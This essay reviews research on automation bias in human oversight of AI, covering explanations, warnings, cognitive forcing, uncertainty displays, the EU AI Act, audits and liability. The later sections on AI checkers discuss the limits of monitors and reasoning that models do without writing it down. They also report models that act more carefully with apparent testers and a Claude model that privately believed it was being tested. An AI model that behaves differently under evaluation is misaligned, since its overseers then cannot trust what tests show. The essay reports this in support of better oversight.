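### Explanations that make every answer more convincing

If an AI explains its answer, a reader might notice a flaw in the reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this by having people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and a figure for its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people got 89% right without an explanation and 88% with one.

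This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations, including a supporting argument for each wrong answer. This may be why accuracy fell when the AI was wrong, since someone who can't find the flaw in such an argument has more reason to accept the answer than someone who saw no argument.

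In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined whether explanations lead people to abandon correct judgments. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that its answers were wrong half the time, and participants got no feedback.

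Over the 12 decisions, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The reported correlations imply about 1.14 harmful switches with explanations and 0.85 without, and about 0.64 helpful switches with explanations and 0.56 without. Both differences could be due to chance, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that explanations themselves did harm.

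Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from how well participants felt they understood the AI. Those who felt they understood it better also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more frequent harmful switches. With these beliefs held constant, participants who felt they understood the AI better made fewer harmful switches. However, the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but measured the feeling of understanding after the decisions. People who had followed the AI may have called it clear and competent to justify what they had done.

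The overall association between this feeling and switching was also almost the same for harmful switches (0.173) as for helpful ones (0.174). Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that people who thought the AI was clearer followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations do help. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could check the AI's answer by tracing the line.

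The highlighted line reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. It also made people more accurate overall on the largest mazes, so they had not become suspicious of everything the AI suggested. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, probably because following them is hard work too. In a version where the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants followed a wrong answer.

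Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer much easier than solving the problem alone. The earlier formula gives the same result. Suppose choosing the wrong maze exit costs 50 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a check catches every error. A check is then worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds at $12 an hour, so it is worth spending ten seconds tracing a line but not two minutes solving a large maze.

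Many AI explanations don't meet this condition. If a chatbot wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and supports this with a paragraph about blood clotting, a patient would need to know some pharmacology to find the mistake. The mazes were also unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer can have no fault that an ordinary reader would notice.

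*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment that suggests ways to reduce overreliance on chatbots. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or self-contradictory explanations. Sources give people evidence from outside the AI, although *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly. Links also help only the people who open them, and the chatbot that misled Jake Moffatt had linked to the correct rule.

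### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are easy to add, and many chatbots already display one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments on a fictional disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colors. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

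In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

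| What people read | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2:** general warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3:** general warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

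Vicente and Matute recommend emphasizing errors rather than accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the only significant difference between two groups was that between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the pictures with AI.

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. Averaged over both experiments, it reduced errors by about 8 percentage points. Vicente and Matute argue that in the third experiment the warning also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later. Once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had AI, while the unwarned group did. But this doesn't show that the warned and unwarned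 groups differed from each other.

Even with the warning, most of the harm from the AI remained. In the third experiment, people made about 1.9 errors over the first 60 pictures without AI, 3.8 with AI and a warning, and 3.9 with AI and no warning.

Warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the AI was right. However, most of those pictures were so easy that people would have classified them correctly without the AI. The experiments therefore can't show whether warnings make people reject correct advice they need.

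In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. In both groups, those who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They had a good idea of how often the AI was wrong and could see the cells for themselves, so difficulty judging the AI's quality explains little of their overreliance. Automation bias is a much better explanation, though participants received a fixed fee and had little reason to look carefully.

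A warning may work differently when the task is hard. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2024) gave 400 people logic questions and photographs of objects to count, with advice that was good about half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of three remedies that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. But it did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because a reminder to verify has limited value to someone who can't tell which argument is sound. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right before the advice and 46% after it. If they had always known whether to follow it, they would have reached 62%.

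### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

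The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the most carbohydrates. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows results for the choice of ingredient to replace. It combines the three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | AI with ordinary display | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
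| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed because people also accepted fewer correct suggestions. The figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. If people responded the same way at any error rate, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This threshold is rough, but when an AI is highly accurate, forcing can prevent few errors and may lead people to reject many correct suggestions.

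Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it less did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong, although they may need the help more. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worse with the designs they trusted and liked most, which could discourage companies from adopting more effective ones.

Other researchers have had less success with forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing can make people form an opinion without giving them the knowledge they need to judge well.

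### Letting people and AI judge separately

A person who decides before seeing the AI's answer still has to choose between that answer and their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure that removes this choice. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and the majority wins.

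If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is

*h* × *a* + *h*² × (1 − *a*) + *h* × (1 − *h*) × *a*.

The procedure is right when the first person and the AI are both right, when both people are right and the AI is wrong, or when only the first person is wrong. If both people and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time. It needs the second person in the 32% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. In practice the gain is smaller, because people and AI often find the same cases difficult.

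Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. They combined answers from people who had worked without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. Separate judgment was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

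But the improvement did not come from rejecting more wrong AI answers. The table shows what happened when the first person disagreed with the AI.

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Correct result with ordinary AI advice | 34% | 80% |
| Correct result with separate judgment | 71% | 47% |

With ordinary advice, people mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person in the new procedure sided with the AI much more often when it was right, but also more often when it was wrong. On these figures, separate judgment adds about eight correct answers per 100 cases and loses about four.

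Automation bias can't have caused the losses, because neither person saw the AI's answer. The procedure still accepted more wrong AI answers than people with ordinary advice did, because the second person had independently made the same mistake.

The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data, and in about a third on average. At that rate, each additional correct answer requires roughly seven extra judgments. This might be worthwhile for detecting skin cancer but hardly for classifying book reviews. Part of the improvement may also come from the extra labor, since the people with ordinary AI advice had no colleague to consult. A fairer comparison would give them a second opinion as well.

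Results also depend on how accurate the second person is. In the five sets where Berger and colleagues could compare individuals, using someone from the most accurate third improved on ordinary advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. Using someone from the least accurate third made results 1 to 3.3 points worse.

A second opinion is of little use if people can't judge the question at all. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. At those rates, the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of about 69%, so people would do better to copy the AI, if they knew how accurate it was.

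### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI that showed when it was unsure could help people choose which answers to check. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and marks 12 of those and eight correct ones as uncertain. A user who checks only the 20 marked answers could catch 60% of the errors. But if the AI marks right and wrong answers at the same rate, the marks don't help users find errors.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. The researchers gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer that participants could accept or reject. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others shading on the words the AI was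 least sure of.

| Uncertainty display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, by a similar amount whether its answers were right or wrong. One participant group also checked less when shown a score for each step. Its estimated rate of opening links fell from 56% to 32%, and its rate of searching fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people were replacing independent evidence with the AI's assessment of itself.

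The displays may have failed because the scores contained little information about which answers were right. Villavicencio and colleagues note that AI models often express too much confidence in wrong answers, and the team did not select answers with accurate scores. They also balanced the questions by correctness and uncertainty. If high and low uncertainty were equally common among right and wrong answers, no reader could have used the scores to tell which answers were right.

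Confidence scores might help more if they match how often the AI is right. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their AI's scores this way for the review tasks, and told participants after each review whether they had answered correctly. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. But everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed.

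Having AI systems express doubt in words has had mixed results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while a less personal phrase worked less well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people accepted fewer answers when the AI hedged but were no more accurate. It also cites evidence that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback taught people to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong.

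### What might change outside the laboratory

All of these experiments used artificial tasks, except the study of separate judgment, which used existing data. Some of those data came from dermatologists and doctors examining colonoscopies, but nobody in the study used the new procedure to treat a patient. The closest real-world evidence is the Swedish breast cancer trial, but its radiologists could see the areas the AI had marked, so it did not test separate judgment.

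Warnings may lose their effect with repetition. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before a task of about 13 minutes, whereas a chatbot may show the same sentence every day for years. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest showing warnings only when errors are particularly likely. To do that, the provider would need to know where its system is weak.

Cognitive forcing also costs more in daily work than in a short experiment. A 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions a day would take 50 minutes, or $25 of working time at $30 an hour. If the AI were wrong on two of those decisions each day and the wait stopped people from accepting one in six of its errors, it would prevent one mistake every three days, at a cost of $75. That would be cheap for preventing a missed tumor but expensive for preventing a misfiled invoice, and it doesn't account for the correct answers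 that people would reject.

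## What the evidence implies for human oversight of AI

Warnings, waiting times and easily checked explanations make people somewhat better at catching an AI system's errors. Many organizations expect more and rely on a person to notice and correct the system's mistakes. Some laws require this human oversight. How well it works depends a great deal on the position the organization puts that person in.

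### What an overseer needs

To correct an error, an overseer needs evidence from outside the system, the skill to interpret it, enough time, the authority to intervene, and a reason to make the effort. A radiologist reading a mammogram usually has all of these. A clerk who must approve 400 AI-scored benefit claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may have no authority to reverse a score.

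Automation bias and information asymmetry affect different items on this list.

| What the overseer needs | Effect of automation bias | Effect of information asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | It exists, but the overseer doesn't look at it or discounts it | It is missing, or only the provider has it |
| Skill | No direct effect, though skills may fade with heavy reliance on AI | The overseer doesn't know which kinds of error to look for |
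| Time | None | None |
| Authority | None | None |
| A reason to check | The answer already seems settled | The overseer can't tell how often a check would pay |

Neither automation bias nor information asymmetry explains why people may lack the time to check an AI's decision or the authority to overrule it, which depend mainly on their employer. If the analysts who used Lavender had only seconds to approve each target, training them to be more skeptical would not have given them time to check.

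The conditions also depend on one another, so reducing automation bias helps much less when the overseer has little independent evidence to check. In an invented example, such evidence exists for 90% of a system's errors. The overseer looks at it 60% of the time, recognizes the error in 80% of those cases, and corrects 90% of the errors recognized. The overseer therefore corrects 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 39%, of all errors. Training that gets the overseer to look 90% of the time would raise this to 58%. If evidence exists for only 20% of the errors, the same training raises the share corrected from 9% to 13%.

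### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, and systems used for sensitive purposes such as credit scoring, education and asylum decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A general chatbot that someone asks about ibuprofen would not normally count as high-risk.

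Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. However, both people may already have seen the system's match, which would make their judgments less independent than in the procedure that Berger and colleagues studied.

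Article 26 requires the deployer (the organization that uses the system, such as a bank or a public agency) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most stand-alone high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards for complying with the Act and late national arrangements for assessing systems. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new schedule covers the sections containing both articles.

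The same amendment weakened a broader duty on staff training. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The EU's reasons were that the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened small companies. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires, but an office worker who uses an ordinary chatbot may get less training.

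### Is awareness enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for requiring providers to make people aware of automation bias rather than to reduce it. A provider might only add a paragraph to the manual. That might achieve little, since most of the harm remained when Vicente and Matute warned people about AI errors.

The Act also gives the explicit duty to the provider, although Laux and Ruschemeier find that the deployer controls many of the causes. A software company can design the screen and write the instructions, but the bank that buys the system decides how many cases each employee handles and whether to penalize those who overrule the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A provider could reduce that effort by improving the screen, and a deployer could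 by assigning fewer cases.

Laux and Ruschemeier also offer a more favorable reading of the law. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that a notice that changes nothing would not satisfy it. They think Article 26 plausibly makes deployers responsible for the causes of automation bias that they control, even though it does not name the bias. This reading is sensible because a duty to enable awareness would have little purpose unless it was meant to help overseers catch more errors, though courts cannot test it until the duties apply.

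The Act's vagueness also has some advantages. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias, and a remedy that works for one task may fail for another. Highlighted routes, for example, seemed to fail on the smaller mazes. A law that prescribed a particular display could have locked in the wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should instead refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

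A greater weakness is that the Act names only the error of trusting AI too much. Overseers can also reject correct output, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did when they gave the AI too little weight. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design systems to encourage this, because rejecting good advice does not look like automation bias. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted more human error in order to keep people in charge. That choice may be defensible, but some of the harm falls on people who are wrongly refused loans. A duty to help overseers calibrate their trust would cover both kinds of mistake.

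The Act also leaves some human reviewers unprotected. It can exempt a system from the high-risk category if the system only supplements a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the reviewer may still defer to the machine. Human review is then part of the reason for the exemption, but Article 14 does nothing to help the reviewer.

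### Proving that oversight failed

Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce, because one wrong approval rarely shows whether the official deferred to the system or studied the case and made the same mistake independently. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine time stamps showing how long overseers spent on each case, or what overseers knew about automation bias. An approval after three seconds would be suspicious, but an official could also leave a case open for five minutes without reading it.

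People also sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails this test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably think the choice was fair. If the overseer approves it, it is hard to show that automation bias was the reason.

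For tasks with clear answers, an organization can get better evidence of how well its staff catch mistakes by planting errors, as the researchers did in their experiments. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons. If a benefits agency planted 50 wrong recommendations over several months and its staff caught 30, the agency would know that they catch about 45% to 75% of such errors. It would have to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them. Also planting correct but surprising recommendations would show whether staff simply reject anything unusual.

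Laux and Ruschemeier describe empirical testing as a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost. Testing could reasonably start where mistakes are most serious. The results would also help an agency decide what to fix. If staff miss errors that were visible on their screens, the agency can change the screens or the workload, but if staff had no way to see the errors, it needs better information from the provider.

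### Disclosure and outside testing

Users and overseers can't easily find out for themselves how reliable a system is. Suppose one chatbot gets 1% of drug questions wrong and another gets 2%. A person who asks each one 100 questions and checks every answer perfectly still has a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first and a 13% chance of finding none in the second. A tester with 10,000 questions would find about 100 errors in one and 200 in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

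The provider could run this test and publish the result, but companies often disclose less than that. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score major AI developers on what they make public, reported an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some criteria and added companies, so the drop is not an exact measure of how behavior changed. A high score also doesn't mean that a system is accurate. Much of the index covers topics such as training data and computing power, which are useful to researchers but do little to help a patient judge drug advice.

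Error rates for the tasks people use a system for, including those it does badly, would be more useful. When Bhattacharya and colleagues gave participants accuracy information, the participants avoided the harm from the worst AI. But companies can still choose tests that make their systems look good, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that outside testers have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and few such experts are available to hire.

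A test may also fail to represent ordinary use. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but their direction is worrying, because a system that is more careful with testers than with customers will look better in tests than it is in ordinary use, like the lemons with high accuracy labels in the market experiment.

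### Certification and liability

Certification turns test results into something simpler, such as a mark that a system has met a standard. The buyer then needs to trust the certifier but doesn't need to understand the tests. Under the AI Act, though, providers can assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so the party with the most information and the strongest interest in a good result often does the certifying. AI companies also update their products frequently, and a certificate for one version may be weak evidence that the next meets the standard.

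A certificate may also fail to reward a company for building a more reliable system if too few users understand the certificate, as in the "quality trap" that Zhang and colleagues describe. A mandatory minimum standard would avoid this problem because it would protect even users who have never heard of it. But a badly chosen standard keeps out useful systems, including cheap ones that are better than no help at all.

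Liability can make a company pay for harm even if its customers never learn how good the product is. In principle, this gives the company a reason to use what it knows about the product. In Erlei's experiments, liability made consumers more willing to approach AI experts, but it did not stop overcharging.

People can sue only over harm they notice and can trace to the product. Suppose wrong answers from a medical chatbot cause 1,000 people $5,000 of harm each, and 5% of them notice the cause and win compensation. The company pays $250,000 for $5 million of harm. If fixing the fault would cost $1 million, liability alone gives the company no financial reason to fix it.

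Rules on evidence can help. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. In some cases, they will also be able to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the victim to prove. This presumption is almost the reverse of the one postmasters faced in the Horizon cases. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses like Jake Moffatt's.

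### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some heads of AI companies now want governments to require outside testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed five principles for US legislation on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits; outside evaluators who work inside the companies; limits on AI systems improving themselves; and control over the pace of progress across the industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing, evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access", and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

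This would reduce the information asymmetry between companies and governments. It would do less for ordinary users, because the tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. A model could pass all of them and still give bad advice about warfarin. Sharing sensitive findings only with evaluators and regulators makes sense for a cyberattack risk, but patients and doctors can use a model's error rate on medical questions only if they can see it.

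Amodei argues that the rules should be mandatory because one company's defection could endanger everyone. The evidence so far gives some reason to doubt voluntary promises. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but in early December *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and "no real enforcement".

Critics question whether evaluators inside a company would remain independent. Chiodo told Krywko that the evaluators would go for drinks with the staff, make friends and find it harder to criticize them. Anthropic would also keep the right to remove proprietary or security-sensitive information from the evaluators' reports. Amodei has ruled out removing a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but readers can't easily tell why something is missing from a report. Letting a regulator see the full version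 would help. Rotating evaluators between companies and paying them from a common fund would also help, because no company could then choose or reward its own evaluators.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and risk assessments, but that these costs do not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic is plausible, since a $2 million assessment is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 40% for one that takes in $5 million.

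The strength of this objection depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a law could exempt companies that only adapt one for a narrow purpose. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates consider smaller models dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. If they are right, Sacks's problem is harder to avoid, because rules that address the risk from small models would also impose costs on small companies.

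Anthropic's interests also deserve attention. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Economic theory doesn't settle the question of motive, because a company would want mandatory testing either to show buyers that its product is unusually safe or to burden its rivals. More useful questions are who would write the tests and whether a small competitor with a good product could afford to pass them.

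Sacks holds that developers are responsible for making AI safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Developers know the most about their systems, but without outside testing or strong liability, the information asymmetry remains because the public has to take their word for what they found.

### Letting a second AI system do the checking

Another response to weak human oversight is to replace some of it with automated checks, as Anthropic did by making one the default in Claude Code. An automated checker can examine every output without getting bored.

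An automated checker may catch more errors than people do, even if it has serious blind spots. Suppose people read one output in five and catch 80% of the errors in those they read, which is 16% of all errors. The checker reads every output, but half of the errors come from weaknesses it shares with the system it checks. If it catches 10% of those and 80% of the others, it will catch 45% overall. However, about 82% of the errors it misses will come from the shared weaknesses. The provider may miss the same errors in its own tests, particularly if it uses similar models to run them.

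When one AI system checks another, the user has to trust both, often from the same company, without knowing how often either is wrong. The check is more useful when it brings in evidence from outside the first system, such as by running a program or searching a court database for a cited case. Having a checker only reread the answer is closer to asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

Some oversight relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Researchers at Anthropic worry that this will become less effective because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's latest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder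 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool with two parts. One turns the numbers that make up this activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstruction. The tool helped Anthropic find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

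An overseer should still be careful with these descriptions. Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model they examine, and training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could include a false detail, read as fluently as an accurate one, and still contain enough information to reconstruct the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rightly confirmed their case studies with independent methods, but few overseers could do the same. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, yet Lindsey writes that they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

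Automated checks may work best when they direct people's attention. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and an automated checker flags 45 of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. People then have 243 actions to review instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five is harmful instead of one in a hundred. Both changes should make them more attentive, since people are worse at spotting things that are rare. The other 55 harmful actions would still get through, so someone outside the company should regularly plant errors to measure what the checker misses.

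### When users should not have to supervise

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For many AI errors, that party is the provider or deployer. If a million customers each take two minutes to check the same chatbot answer, they spend more than 33,000 hours in total, whereas a company such as Air Canada could check it once against its own policy.

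The case for relieving consumers of the duty to check AI output is strongest where they could not check it anyway. A patient has no practical way to test a chatbot's knowledge of herbal medicines, so telling the patient to "verify important information" assigns a responsibility the patient lacks the means to carry out. An employer who buys a system has more bargaining power and can ask for test results, but a small medical practice may be little better able to do this than its patients. In both cases, it makes more sense for the provider to test the system, with outside checks.

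Consumers should still check what only they can know. A traveler is the best judge of whether an itinerary suits them, and a patient has to tell the chatbot about an allergy. Users also share some responsibility when a check is easy and other people would bear the loss, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case the AI invented.

People subject to an AI-assisted decision need a different kind of protection, because they did not choose the system and can't stop using it. They may also have evidence that no overseer has. For example, a loan applicant with irregular income might have a signed contract for the next two years that is not in the lender's data. A right to contest the decision lets the applicant present that evidence to someone who can use it.

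The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions, people usually have the right to contest them and ask for human intervention. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough, so an employee who approves whatever the score recommends does not remove the applicant's rights. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may still count as automated even if the company meets the AI Act's oversight duties and has made its staff aware of automation bias.

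A right to contest decisions can't replace good testing. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 benefit claims, a quarter of those claimants object, and reviewers correct 80% of the cases they see. That helps 40 people and leaves 160 without the money. Those who don't object may have the least time or confidence. The agency can help the other 160 only if it treats repeated successful objections as a sign that the system is faulty and looks for similar cases.

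The reviewer also needs information other than the original score, and the person objecting to the decision needs access to the relevant records, which the postmasters in the Horizon cases lacked.
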